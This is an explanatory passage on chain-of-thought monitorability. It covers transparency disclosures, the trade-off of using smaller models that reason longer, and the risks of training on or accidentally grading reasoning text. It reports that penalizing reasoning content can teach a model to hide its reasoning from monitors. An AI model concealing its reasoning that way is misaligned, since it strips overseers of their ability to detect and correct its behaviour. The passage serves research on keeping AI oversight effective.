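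For commercial models, that usually requires the developer's cooperation. The technology news site The Stack reports that Astra's model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes an independent review by AISI. The review found Astra more opaque than its predecessors. draganover wants all frontier companies to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems their models can solve without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes publishing an indicator for each of its five conditions, so readers can see where monitoring first fails.

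If a model does too much reasoning without writing it out, a developer can use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining budgets differed by a factor of about 100, and found that a small model with more reasoning could often come close to a large model with little reasoning, while being easier to monitor. The small model uses more computation to answer and is slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Users may also have to wait longer. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one clearly departed from the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

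Developers can also limit training on the reasoning text itself, because penalizing its content can teach a model to hide its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this risk among several ways of losing monitorability.

If developers don't train on the reasoning text, they can't directly train a model to reason more briefly, avoid offensive content or use sound steps. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that training on the reasoning could make some models substantially safer. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement. They make no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought, because users could report problems but developers would come under pressure to train the text to look safe.

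A policy of not grading the chain of thought is also hard to follow perfectly. OpenAI has accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. A small amount of such training may therefore do little harm, but this doesn't establish how much is safe.

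Even when developers grade only the final answer, training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers track monitorability during training and consider returning to an earlier version of the model if it falls, which means losing whatever the later training had improved. These measures can help keep written reasoning readable, but better pretraining can still reduce how much a model needs to write.
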